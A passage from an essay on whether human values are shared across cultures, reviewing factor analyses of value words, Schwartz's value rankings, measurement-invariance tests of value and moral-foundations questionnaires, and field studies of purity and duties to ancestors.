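*German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* makes the second choice explicit. It uses ratings of 641 Dutch value words by 634 people and of 496 German ones by 456 people, and extracts every solution from one factor to eight in each language. A one-factor solution places all disagreement between people on a single dimension. Each further factor separates something that the previous solution had merged, and the researcher decides when to stop. In the invented table, stopping after one factor would have covered half the variance but missed that obedience and wealth are unrelated.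 Aavik and Allik's six Estonian factors correlated with one another enough to produce a single broader dimension above them.

The choice of words matters at least as much. A factor needs several words that vary together, so a concern with only one word on the list usually can't produce a factor. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* describes two questionnaires psychologists use for the same subject. One has 57 statements and yields Schwartz's nineteen values, while the other has 18 items and yields six. Both have three items per value, so the designers had largely settled the number of values before anyone answered.

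Comparing languages removes still more words. In *Values in a Cross-Cultural Triangle*, De Raad, Morales-Vives and colleagues looked for a structure common to Dutch, Austrian German and Spanish, using lists of 641, 496 and 566 words. They translated the words into English and compared factors on the words that each pair of languages shared. The earlier comparison of Dutch and German used 168 common items, about a quarter of the Dutch list. Some of the other words may have dropped out only because their translations didn't match. But if Dutch speakers had a concern with no German counterpart, the words for it would be dropped too.

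In a commentary on the three-language study, Schwartz dismissed most of the study's criticisms of starting from theory. De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017) replied in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values* by comparing how well theory and the dictionary cover the domain of values. The dictionary has an advantage in coverage because it includes words that no theorist would have thought of. But it also includes many near-synonyms, and a cluster of them can produce a factor even when the concern behind it is minor.

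Dimensions can also merge or separate depending on who answers. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that achievement, power over people and power over resources were clearly distinct by all their statistical criteria in only 22 of the 49 groups. They were more distinct in countries with higher human development. The researchers suggest that where life is less secure, people have more need to pursue their own interests and less reason to distinguish between ways of doing so. Adjusting for similarly worded items made the three values distinct in the other groups too, so wording may explain part of the pattern.

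Questionnaires about morality in particular show the same instability. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), a review of research on personality and values, counted 34 articles that used Schwartz's instruments and 10 that used measures of moral foundations, the best-known set of moral dimensions. The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers five of them: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues revised it with data from 25 populations and split fairness in two. Equality means that everyone gets the same, and proportionality means that people get what they have earned. The old questionnaire could give the same fairness score to a person who wanted equal pay and a person who wanted pay by results, though they would vote against each other. (Whether purity is a single concern, or a moral concern at all, is a separate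 dispute.)

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and he takes his list of problems from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. His seven solutions are helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting what others already possess. In 2019 Curry and colleagues built a questionnaire around these seven and found that a seven-factor model fitted their data, while the five-factor model of the original moral foundations did not.

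Curry and two colleagues avoided the no-variance problem by searching ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgements of the seven kinds of behaviour. Of 962 judgements, 961 were favourable. These figures vary too little for factor analysis, but they are the kind of evidence that would reveal a universal concern. However, they depend on what ethnographers chose to write down, and people who approve of bravery may not value it for its own sake.

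None of the moral questionnaires would cover everything in Ana's town budget. Clinics might count as care and meeting places as loyalty, but gardens don't clearly fit any of the moral foundations or any of Curry's seven. So a machine that gives no weight to beauty could answer every item the same way a person does.

### A ranking common to most nations

Schwartz and Bardi looked for agreement using averages, which are more informative than factors about what people share. They had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students from 54. Respondents rated each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance).

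In all three sets of samples, benevolence had the highest average rating, self-direction and universalism took the next two places, and power came last. The researchers correlated each nation's ten average ratings with the averages of the others in its set. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 national samples, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students. Chile, the least typical of the 13, had a correlation of 0.80.

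Africa was the exception. The mean correlation with the worldwide pattern was 0.80 for African teachers and 0.73 for students, and every black African sample rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. The students from Fiji and the Philippines did the same. Some of these samples gave less reliable answers, but poor data can't fully explain the difference, because the African samples agreed closely with one another (0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students). People in these countries seem to prioritize the same ten values differently, which is what reweighting would look like.

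Schwartz and Bardi explain the common ranking by what groups need to survive. Families and other close groups would fall apart without loyalty and help, so parents teach benevolence early and often. Groups also need people to work and solve problems, which favours self-direction, and they need to allow some pleasure so that members don't withdraw. Power comes last because pursuing it threatens cooperation. They consider this account plausible but don't claim to have proved it.

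*Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand already had the value priorities typical of adults. This doesn't show whether those priorities come from human nature or upbringing, because even seven-year-olds have had years of instruction from adults. None of the six countries is in the region where adults depart from the pattern.

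A shared ranking is evidence against the idea that each culture sets its values independently. The ratings also suggest that most people hold all ten concerns. Respondents could have written 0, but Schwartz and Bardi note that they generally rated values from somewhat to very important. People may flatter themselves on such forms, but their answers predict some behaviour, including voting, choice of career and willingness to cooperate.

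But agreement on a ranking is a weak test for omitted concerns. Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings of $n$ items, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's places in the two lists. Take a machine that ranks the ten values exactly as the average nation does, except that it gives no importance to stimulation, which includes novelty. Stimulation drops from eighth place to tenth, while tradition and power each move up one. The squared differences add up to 6, and $\rho$ is 0.96. The median among Schwartz and Bardi's 13 national samples was 0.91. By this measure a machine with no interest in novelty would look more typical than most nations. If it lacked benevolence instead, $\rho$ would fall to 0.45, so the test does detect the loss of a concern at the top of the list. The correlations quoted earlier use the ratings themselves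 and would react more strongly to a zero, but they still couldn't show whether one large gap or several small ones had lowered the figure.

The example also shows that a low rank doesn't make a concern dispensable. Yudkowsky puts boredom among the three values whose loss would do the most damage, yet people around the world rate excitement and novelty near the bottom. Both could be right. Respondents already have some variety in their lives, and few of them are imagining a life without any, so they may be reporting how much they want more. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, that is closer to sensitivity than to weight.

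The ranking also depends on how finely researchers divide the values. Universalism, which covers care for nature as well as concern for equality and justice, is near the top of the list of ten. When Schwartz and Cieciuch ranked the nineteen narrower values by their typical averages, concern for equality and justice came fifth but care for nature came twelfth. Someone who relied on the shorter list would overestimate how much people say they care about nature compared with, for example, their own safety.

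### Differences within and between countries

National averages can agree even if people within each country disagree widely. To separate the two, researchers divide the total variance in answers into a part $B$ that lies between countries and a part $W$ that lies among people within them, and calculate

$$\text{country share} = \frac{B}{B+W}$$

A share of 0 means that knowing someone's country doesn't help predict their answer, and a share of 1 means that everyone in the same country gives the same answer.

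Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined three datasets, each measuring values differently: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in the World Values Survey from 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence were important and widely agreed on everywhere. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that members of a culture share with one another but not with outsiders.

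Fischer and Schwartz also considered whether countries might only appear to agree because people judge themselves against their neighbours. A fairly obedient person in a very obedient country might call herself average, which would make countries look more alike than they are. They ruled out this explanation, as well as national habits in using rating scales. Researchers use separate tests to check whether a given score means the same thing in two countries.

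Values count as universal if differences between countries explain little enough of the variation in them, but how little is partly a matter of convention. *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* describes the effects found in earlier work as small to moderate and notes that there is no agreed threshold. It therefore uses personality as a benchmark, because few people think culture determines personality.

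The share of variance that lies between countries also depends heavily on the topic. In the latest wave of the World Values Survey, with 87,882 respondents in 59 countries, it averages about 31 percent for questions on sexuality and 26 percent for religion, but less than 10 percent for the qualities people want in children. Even for sexuality, more than two thirds of the variance is among people in the same country. Schwartz's questionnaires ask about broad goals such as safety and kindness, which people agree on more easily than divorce or prayer.

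The country share could be small even if many people lacked values that others held. If half the people in every country rated friendship 7 and the other half rated it 0, every national average would be 3.5 and the country share would be zero, even though half of all people lacked a value that the other half held strongly. Neither averages nor correlations between averages can rule this out. Individual answers could, because Schwartz's original scale has a separate mark for "not important". Researchers could count how many people chose it for each value, then check whether those people also gave the value no weight in their choices.

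## Tests of whether questionnaires measure the same concern across countries

Schwartz and Bardi found that respondents in African samples rate conformity unusually high, which looks like giving more weight to a shared concern. That reading assumes that the conformity items measure the same thing in Africa as elsewhere. If respondents in two places understand an item differently, or give different ratings for the same amount of concern, their averages aren't comparable. Psychologists say a questionnaire has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups, and they test for this at three levels of strictness.

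### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Suppose researchers want to compare how much people care about friendship in two invented countries, Arland and Borland. They ask people how far they agree, from 0 to 10, that they would help a friend move house, keep a friend's secret, and lend a friend money. The usual model treats each answer as a straight line plus random error:

$$x = \tau + \lambda f$$

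Here $f$ is how much the respondent cares about friendship. The loading $\lambda$ is how many points the answer rises for each extra unit of $f$, and the intercept $\tau$ is the expected answer from someone with no concern for friendship.

Configural invariance means that the same items group together in both countries. It would fail if lending were a religious duty in Borland and answers about lending therefore varied with people's piety rather than with their answers about secrets and moving house. When it holds, researchers can conclude little more than that a similar cluster of attitudes exists in both places.

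Metric invariance means that the loadings are equal too. If one more unit of concern raised the lending answer by a full point in Arland but by a fifth of a point in Borland, the item would be a poor measure of concern for friends in Borland. With equal loadings, researchers can compare across countries how concern relates to other things, such as whether people who care more about their friends also give more to charity.

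Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts across countries, so that people with the same level of concern have the same expected answer. Suppose every loading is 1, but Borland has few banks and people there routinely lend to one another.

| Statement | Expected answer in Arland | Expected answer in Borland |
|---|---|---|
| Help a friend move | 1 + f | 1 + f |
| Keep a friend's secret | 2 + f | 2 + f |
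| Lend a friend money | 1 + f | 4 + f |

Someone with $f = 4$ would answer 5, 6 and 5 in Arland, but 5, 6 and 8 in Borland. The Borlander's average is a full point higher although the two people care equally. The configural and metric tests would not detect this, because adding a constant to every Borlander's third answer doesn't change any correlation within Borland. The same shift can also hide a real difference, since a Borlander with $f = 3$ would have the same average as an Arlander with $f = 4$. So researchers need scalar invariance before they can compare averages.

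Researchers fit the model several times, adding one set of equality constraints at a time, and check how much worse it fits. They often measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 0 if the model does no better than assuming the items are unrelated and 1 if it fits perfectly. The conventional target is 0.95. As a rule of thumb, researchers often reject a set of constraints if adding it lowers the CFI by more than 0.01.

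### Schwartz's values in twenty countries

*Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) applied these tests to European Social Survey answers from 39,596 people in 19 European countries and Israel. The survey interviews representative national samples every two years. It has room for only 21 short descriptions of people, two for each of Schwartz's ten values and a third for universalism.

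The answers didn't separate all ten values in any of the countries. Some pairs were so highly correlated that the researchers had to merge them, which left between five and eight values depending on the country. Of the 61 merged pairs, 59 were neighbours on Schwartz's circle. For the joint analysis, the researchers combined power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven values. They also let four items count towards values those items weren't written to measure.

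With these changes, the CFI was 0.914 for the configural model and 0.905 for the metric model. Davidov and colleagues accepted both and concluded that the seven values probably mean the same thing in all 20 countries. When they required equal intercepts, the CFI fell to 0.816 and they rejected the model. Researchers could therefore use the survey to study how values relate to voting or views on immigration in each country, but they couldn't rank all 20 countries by how much people care about security.

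The merger of universalism and benevolence matters for questions about scope, because the two values differ mainly in whose welfare they cover. Analyses of individual countries did not separate them in 12 of the 20 countries. The short questionnaire may be the cause, because longer versions separate all ten values. However, multidimensional scaling, the mapping method behind Schwartz's circle, separated all ten in 15 of the 20 countries with the same short questionnaire.

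### The moral foundations

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has done less well. In its main early study, 80 percent of respondents were American, and all had visited a website to learn about their own morals. In 2020 the psychologists Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier published a test of the 20-item short version in 27 countries on five continents, with about 8,000 people recruited through universities and colleges. National samples ranged from 139 people in Mexico to 411 in Morocco.

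Iurino and Saucier divided the countries into three sets of nine to adjust the model on one set and check the result on another. In all nine countries of the first set, the standard five-factor model produced at least one correlation above 1 between factors. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so such an estimate usually means that the answers contain fewer separate factors than the model requires. The researchers then pooled the nine countries and looked for the factors closest to the five foundations. Only 10 of the 20 items were tied most strongly to the foundation they were written for. The adjusted model ran in six countries of the second set but only two of the third.

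Iurino and Saucier then tested all the levels in the six countries where the adjusted model ran. The table compares their CFI values with those for Schwartz's values.

| Questionnaire | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's values, seven factors, 20 countries | 0.914 | 0.905 | 0.816 |
| Moral foundations, adjusted five factors, 6 countries | 0.870 | 0.819 | 0.621 |

At the metric level, model fit drops by 0.009 for Schwartz's values, just within the rule of thumb, and by 0.051 for the moral foundations, which exceeds it. Both questionnaires clearly fail at the scalar level.

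Doğruyol, Alper and Yılmaz (2019), in *The Five-Factor Model of the Moral Foundations Theory Is Stable*, got a more favorable result using the short questionnaire in 30 societies. They found the same five factors in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD cultures. But the loadings differed, so the questionnaire passed the configural test and failed the metric one. "Stable" in the title therefore refers to which items go together. Even if Doğruyol and colleagues are right, nobody could use these scores to say that one society cares more about purity than another. The two results may differ partly because a comparison between broad groups of countries can succeed even if the model fails in some individual countries, where samples are smaller.

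The revised questionnaire does better. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 3,902 people in 19 nations, about 205 in each. The six-foundation model had a CFI of 0.896, below the usual target, but two other measures of fit met their targets. The researchers took this as strong evidence of configural invariance.

For the stricter levels, Atari and colleagues used a newer technique called alignment. Instead of requiring every loading and intercept to be equal, it looks for a solution in which most of them nearly match and a few differ a lot. By convention, researchers accept up to 25 percent exceptions. Each foundation has six items, so across 19 nations it has 114 intercepts. Exceptions made up 5.3 percent of the intercepts for care, 16.7 percent for authority and 24.6 percent for loyalty. Loyalty had 28 exceptions, and one more would have put it over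 the limit. Purity failed with 39.5 percent. Atari and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare national averages for the other five foundations but should be cautious about purity.

They attribute most of the problems with purity to Argentina, where all six intercepts differed from those in other countries, and Chile, where four did. But those ten are fewer than a quarter of the 45 exceptions, so the problem is more widespread than this suggests. The worst item, which describes the human body as a temple that houses something sacred, was more closely related to authority than to purity in the pooled data.

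### What a failed test can mean

A questionnaire can fail these tests for different reasons, one of which is that a country lacks the concern altogether. If no one in Borland cared about friendship, $f$ would be 0 for everybody and the answers would differ only through random error. The three items wouldn't correlate, and the configural test would fail. As with factor analysis, the result would be the same if all Borlanders cared about friendship equally strongly. The average answers could help distinguish the two cases, since people who care nothing for friendship should give answers near the intercepts.

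If people in a country lacked a moral concern, their answers to the items about it should not correlate with one another. Iurino and Saucier instead found that answers about different foundations were too closely related. Their result is therefore poor evidence that any of the 27 countries lacks a moral foundation. The standard model failed in Kenya and Taiwan, but also in the United States, where most of the people in the original research lived.

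The concern may also exist in both countries but have different content. People in one country may think of lending as central to friendship, while people in another see it as a business matter. The temple item could divide people this way, since one person might read it as a remark about God and another as advice about diet.

Mistranslation is an obvious possible cause, and Iurino and Saucier checked for it by having a second translator turn the text back into the original language and comparing the two versions. But it can't be the whole explanation, because respondents in the United States, India and Kenya all answered in English, and the standard model failed in all three countries. In 2016, D. E. Davis and colleagues found that the scores of Black and White American students had equal loadings but unequal intercepts, even though the study involved no translation.

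People in some countries may also simply give higher marks. This habit is harder to detect than the other problems. If every Borlander added a point to every answer, then with all the loadings at 1,

$$(\tau + 1) + f = \tau + (f + 1)$$

The left side describes people who exaggerate by a point, and the right side describes honest people who care one unit more. Both groups give the same answers, so the data would pass the scalar test and researchers would report a difference in values that doesn't exist. The test detects exaggeration only if it affects some items more than others. Schwartz and Bardi's correlations between nations avoid this problem, because adding a constant to all ten of a nation's averages leaves the correlation unchanged. The correlations could still be distorted if only the conformity items, for example, had higher intercepts in Africa.

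The problems may also have come from how the study was run. Iurino and Saucier note that their respondents answered for money rather than out of curiosity, that everyone saw the questions in the same order, that the questionnaire was short, and that the national samples were small. But the Social Axioms Survey, a questionnaire about how the world works, had similar problems in only two countries when tested on the same pool of respondents. Iurino and Saucier suggest that this is because an international team designed it from the start, while psychologists developed the moral foundations items in the West and then used them elsewhere.

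### Partial and approximate invariance

Researchers can sometimes still compare averages when a scalar test fails. Under partial invariance, they let the mismatched intercepts differ between countries and compare averages using the items that still match, as long as each concern has at least two of them. In the friendship example, they would let the lending item's intercept differ and rely on the items about secrets and moving house.

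Davidov and colleagues compared Denmark and Spain after letting five of the 21 intercepts differ between the countries. These were the intercepts for the items on modesty, proper behaviour, equal treatment, loyalty to friends and success, and freeing them raised the CFI to 0.92. On the survey's six-point scale, Spaniards put 0.91 points more weight on security than Danes did, and 0.42 points more on power and achievement. Danes put 0.40 points more weight on pleasure, and the two countries did not differ on stimulation. These figures are some of the better evidence that two peoples hold the same concerns in different proportions.

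But partial invariance depends on an assumption that researchers can't confirm from the answers. In Borland, the lending answer is three points too high relative to the other two. The data would look the same if Borlanders cared three units more about friendship and some local custom lowered their answers about secrets and moving house by three points each. Researchers treat the lending question as the exception because the alternative requires two exceptions instead of one. That is usually sensible, but it could be wrong if most of the items share a bias.

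The argument for approximate invariance is that strict tests reject questionnaires that work well enough. No two countries have exactly equal intercepts, and a survey of 40,000 people can detect differences too small to matter. *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* analyses 274,447 respondents from 15 countries over six rounds of the European Social Survey. It describes exact scalar invariance as difficult to establish across groups and uses a method that requires only nearly equal intercepts.

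Whether a scale is good enough depends on the size of the difference a researcher wants to establish. If each intercept differs between two countries by at most $d$, the gap between their item averages is off by at most $d$. An intercept error of 0.1 could therefore account for Spain's whole lead of 0.10 over Denmark on conformity and tradition, but it could not reverse the larger gap between the two countries on security.

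The 25 percent rule counts the intercepts that differ and ignores how far apart they are. Atari and colleagues also report a measure of the size of the differences, on which 1 means complete invariance. Purity's intercepts still score lowest, at 0.989, but those of the other five foundations score only slightly higher, between 0.995 and 0.999.

### Evidence for shared dimensions

Of the results so far, the metric invariance of Schwartz's values best supports the idea that people share their concerns. If respondents were thinking of unrelated things, 21 items would be unlikely to have such similar loadings in 20 countries. But the countries are nearly all European, and Davidov and colleagues warn that the result doesn't carry over to other countries or even to later surveys in the same ones.

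For morality, evidence from outside the West is still thin. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* finds limited support there for the structure of the original questionnaire, and cites a comparison of Iran and the United States in which invariance failed. Newer studies have mostly covered one country at a time. In *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025) re-analysed answers to the revised questionnaire from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana to see whether the six foundations form two broader groups, one centred on individuals and the other on communities. In March 2026 Musa, Müller and Hopp published a plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people, in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*. Studies like these can establish whether the items group as expected in one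 country, but placing Ghana and Germany on a common scale would require testing them together.

Even if a questionnaire passed these tests perfectly, the result would cover only the concerns it includes. It would also be better evidence that two groups share a concept than that the concept motivates both groups to act.

When a questionnaire fails one of these tests, Davidov and colleagues suggest also interviewing respondents about how they understood an item. An interviewer in Argentina could ask what people thought of when they read that the body is a temple. If people in one country thought of chastity and people in another thought of healthy eating, the two countries' averages would measure different concerns, and adjusting the intercepts would not make them comparable.

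## Field studies of purity, divinity and duties to ancestors

The best evidence that some human traditions have concerns others lack comes from fieldwork, because an interviewer who asks people why an act is wrong may hear about a concern that no questionnaire lists. The strongest candidates for concerns that only some traditions have are the wish to keep body and soul pure and the duties people owe their ancestors.

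### Food and mourning in Bhubaneswar

Richard Shweder, an anthropologist at the University of Chicago, studied moral ideas in Bhubaneswar, an orthodox Hindu temple town in eastern India. *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller, 1987) compares Brahman and "Untouchable" families there with Christian and Jewish families in Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the university. The researchers interviewed adults and children aged five to thirteen about 39 acts, asking how serious each one was, whether it deserved punishment, and whether it would be wrong everywhere.

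Americans and people in Bhubaneswar both condemned unjustified violence, but they disagreed about a son who eats chicken shortly after his father's death and a widow who eats fish. Americans regarded the rule against widows eating fish as an arbitrary local custom. Brahmans thought that the widow deserved punishment and that her meal would be wrong in any country, even if she ate it in private. All the Indian groups treated rules about food, clothing and the roles of men and women as binding on everyone. Shweder and colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a mere social convention.

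Shweder later sorted the reasons people gave into three ethics, which he and three colleagues discussed in a 1997 essay. In the ethics of autonomy, people think of the self as an individual with preferences, and they talk about harm, rights and justice. In the ethics of community, they think of the self as holding a role in a larger group, and they talk about duty, respect and obedience. In the ethics of divinity, they think of the self as a spiritual being that should stay pure, so an act can degrade the person who does it without injuring anyone else. Shweder's Indian informants moved easily among all three, but he argued that Western morality had narrowed to autonomy. If he is right, many secular Americans may lack a concern with divinity.

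The psychologist Elliot Turiel and two colleagues replied in 1987 that the two groups may differ only in their factual beliefs. People in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her husband's spirit. They also believe that the son's meal of chicken harms his father, by keeping his soul from reaching the afterlife. An American who believed these things would probably object to both meals, because Americans also think it wrong to hurt one's family. On this account, people in both places care about harm but disagree about who can be harmed and how.

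### Harmless but offensive acts in Brazil and Philadelphia

To test Turiel's reply, researchers needed acts that people found offensive but considered harmless. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias wrote five stories. A woman cuts up her old flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then gets too busy. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks it and eats it. (Only adults heard the last story, and Philadelphia's Board of Education refused to let interviewers read the kissing story to children in its public schools.)

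The 360 participants lived in Philadelphia, in Recife in Brazil's poor north-east, or in Porto Alegre in its wealthier south. Half were adults aged 19 to 26 and the rest were children aged 10 to 12, with equal numbers of richer and poorer participants in each city. Interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the participant, and whether someone should stop or punish the actor. They also described one country where people often did the act and another where nobody did, and asked whether either custom was bad. Participants who called the first country's custom bad were treating the act as wrong everywhere, not just where it broke local rules.

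The table shows the average percentage of stories for which adults in each group gave each answer. The last column covers only cases in which a participant had said the act was harmless but would bother them.

| Adults | Would be bothered | Stop or punish | Wrong everywhere | Wrong everywhere though harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 61 | 63 | 70 | 76 |
| Recife, students | 50 | 35 | 26 | 33 |
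| Porto Alegre, poorer | 63 | 57 | 64 | 79 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 44 | 34 | 29 | 28 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 73 | 63 | 63 | 60 |
| Philadelphia, students | 65 | 19 | 14 | 10 |

Class mattered more than city. Poorer adults in Philadelphia were 49 percentage points more likely than students there to call an act wrong everywhere, while students in Recife were only 12 points more likely to do so than students in Philadelphia. City made a bigger difference among children. Richer children in Recife called 82 percent of the acts wrong everywhere, compared with 25 percent in Philadelphia. The class comparison doesn't isolate class, because the richer adults were all university students, and in Philadelphia all the richer participants were White and all the poorer ones were Black.

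Such large differences within a city make it risky to say that a whole culture has or lacks a concern. Wainryb, in *Moral Lives Across Cultures*, criticizes cultural psychology for treating people as interchangeable, even though they argue about their culture's norms and sometimes resist them.

The last column shows that the groups still differed among people who saw no harm, so condemnation didn't depend only on beliefs about harm. The adult groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they saw harm. In all the poorer groups, and among the richer children of Recife, answers about whether an act would bother someone predicted condemnation better than answers about whether it hurt anyone. Among university students, harm was the better predictor.

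This is good evidence that people condemn some acts without being able to name a victim, but weaker evidence for a separate concern with purity. Adults gave reasons from the ethics of divinity, such as sin or human dignity, for only 12 percent of the stories, mostly the one about the chicken. Poorer adults appealed more often to duty and respect. Some just repeated the rule, for instance that you're not supposed to cut up the flag.

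The Philadelphia students are the hardest group to classify. They said 65 percent of the acts would bother them, more than any Brazilian group did, yet they condemned very few. Haidt and colleagues suggest that people like these students accept a rule that disgust alone is no reason to condemn someone. A student who follows that rule might still refuse to eat her own dog because it would feel degrading. She would then have the concern but give it no weight when judging others. If she found the idea of dog meat unpleasant the way she might dislike a bitter vegetable, her disgust would not be evidence about her values. Haidt and colleagues also mention some evidence that students' morality broadens after they leave university, which would be easier to explain if they had the concern all along.

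### Purity as perceived harm

Purity did worst of the moral foundations when Atari and colleagues tested whether a questionnaire measured the same thing in different countries. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) argue that the concept itself is at fault. They reviewed 158 articles that define moral purity and found about nine meanings, including avoiding germs, chastity, self-control, respecting God and keeping to the natural order. Nearly all the definitions (96 percent) combined several meanings, and about three quarters contrasted purity with harm. A category defined that way can include almost any act that people condemn even though it has no obvious victim.

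Gray and colleagues think that people condemn impure acts because they see harm in them. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) argues that people judge an act immoral when they perceive someone intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim, which may be a soul. Cultures differ in whom they consider vulnerable, so Brahmans and Chicagoans could share a concern about harm and still disagree about whether a son may eat chicken just after his father's death.

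The evidence includes ratings of how harmful and how impure various acts are, which had a correlation of 0.89. Participants even rated the acts that researchers had chosen as examples of harm as more impure than those chosen as examples of impurity. In another experiment, participants read about a supposedly harmless act, such as rubbing faeces on a Bible, and afterwards thought that a child seemed to be suffering more.

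The correlation is less decisive than it looks. Suppose people first decide how wrong an act is, and this verdict then affects both ratings. Let $M$ be the variance that the verdict contributes to each rating, and $E$ the variance from everything else, which is unrelated between the two. Then

$$r = \frac{M}{M+E}$$

With $M = 8$ and $E = 1$, the correlation is 0.89 even though neither harm nor impurity caused the verdict. Gray and colleagues suggest that "impurity" may sometimes be a synonym for immorality, but the same could be true of "harm" on a rating scale.

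Haidt and colleagues had already suspected that people sometimes judge an act first and then invent a harm to justify the judgement. One child condemned the woman who cut up her flag and explained, hesitantly, that the rags might clog the drain. Gray and colleagues reply that people could perceive harm as quickly and intuitively as they perceive wrongness. An interview can't easily separate these accounts, because the child would mention the drain under either one.

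Rottman and Young (2019) found that people judge violence and mistreatment more harshly when there is more of it, but that amount and frequency matter much less when they judge purity violations such as sacrilege and deviant sex. Starving ten goats seems worse than starving one, for example, but having sex with a goat once is enough to shock most people. Gray and colleagues answer that sex with a goat is so unusual that a single instance is evidence about the person's character. Experiments that compare it with more ordinary harms can't show whether purity or strangeness makes the difference. A fairer test would compare impure and harmful acts that are equally common.

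Critics writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) raised a more basic problem with an earlier version of the theory. If impurity counts as harm to the soul and disrespect as harm to authority, they argued, then any wrong can be renamed a harm, which still leaves unexplained why people see harm in different acts.

A person's reason for calling an act harmful matters more than the word "harm". A Brahman might object to the chicken because he believes that his father's soul will suffer. He and a Chicagoan then disagree about a fact, but both care about suffering. Or he might say that the meal harms a soul because it makes the soul impure. In that case he objects to impurity itself, and calling it harm doesn't mean that the Chicagoan objects to it too.

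Gray and colleagues also give a reason to think that secular people care about purity. Many American liberals treat the natural environment as sacred, and object to pollution for reasons beyond the harm it does to people. If their objection comes from the same concern that makes religious conservatives value chastity, the two groups share a value but apply it to different things. But the two concerns may be alike only in the words used to describe them. Liberals could care about forests and rivers for their own sake without objecting to defilement in general.

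### What people call immoral

Some apparent differences in values may come from differences in how people use a word. *Immorality East and West* (Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, 2015) reports three studies, with 609, 480 and 443 participants, of what Chinese people and Westerners call immoral. Chinese participants were more likely to use the word for uncivilized behaviour than for exceptionally harmful behaviour, while Westerners linked it closely to harm. *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming* similarly reports that English speakers in the United States distinguish typically immoral acts from typically uncultured ones much more sharply than Mandarin speakers in mainland China do.

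Suppose spitting in the street bothers a woman in Beijing and a man in Boston equally. If a researcher asks whether it is immoral, she might say yes and he might say no, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that he doesn't share her concern. Haidt and colleagues reduced this risk by relying mainly on questions about punishment and foreign customs, which don't use the word "immoral".

### What descendants owe the dead

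In the Confucian tradition, children's duties to their parents continue after the parents die. Children owe them a proper funeral and a period of mourning, then regular offerings and a well-kept grave. They owe similar rites to ancestors they never met. They also have a duty to continue the family line, since the offerings stop when nobody is left to make them. The philosopher Mencius considered having no heir the worst failure of filial piety, the virtue of properly loving and respecting one's parents, elders and ancestors.

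Bedford and Yeh (2019), in *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety*, object that psychologists usually define filial piety by traditional Chinese rules, which makes it hard to study elsewhere. They look instead for the motives behind the rules. In their model, reciprocal filial piety comes from affection and gratitude towards parents, and authoritarian filial piety from obedience to the parental role. Bedford, Yeh and Tan (2022), in *Filial piety as a universal construct*, describe both as universal human motivations. *Applying the dual filial piety model in the United States* compared Asian Americans and Caucasian Americans (276 people in total) and found that the groups differed in authoritarian but not reciprocal filial piety.

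This looks like reweighting, but the model may have made that result more likely because its two motives concern parents, and nearly everyone has had some relationship with a parent. A person who felt no duty to a great-great-grandfather could still score high on both motives. Bedford and Yeh left out the specifically Chinese rules, which made people easier to compare but also excluded the duties that other people are most likely to lack.

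Rites for ancestors remain very common. Pew Research Center's *Religion and Spirituality in East Asian Societies* (2024) reports a survey of Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam, which had 10,390 respondents according to Christianity Today. The survey found that 85 percent of Japanese adults have a family grave and 79 percent had swept or cleaned it in the past year. About 80 percent of Japanese and Taiwanese adults had burned incense to honour their ancestors in that time. The John Templeton Foundation's *East Asians Upend a Western Understanding of Religious Life* gives the figure for Vietnam as 96 percent, though 48 percent of adults there claim no religion.

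People who perform the same rite may have different reasons for it. Religion News Service reports that 36 percent of adults in Taiwan say an ancestor's spirit has visited them. One of them may burn incense for the good of the ancestor. Her brother may burn it out of concern for a living person, their mother, who would be upset if he didn't.

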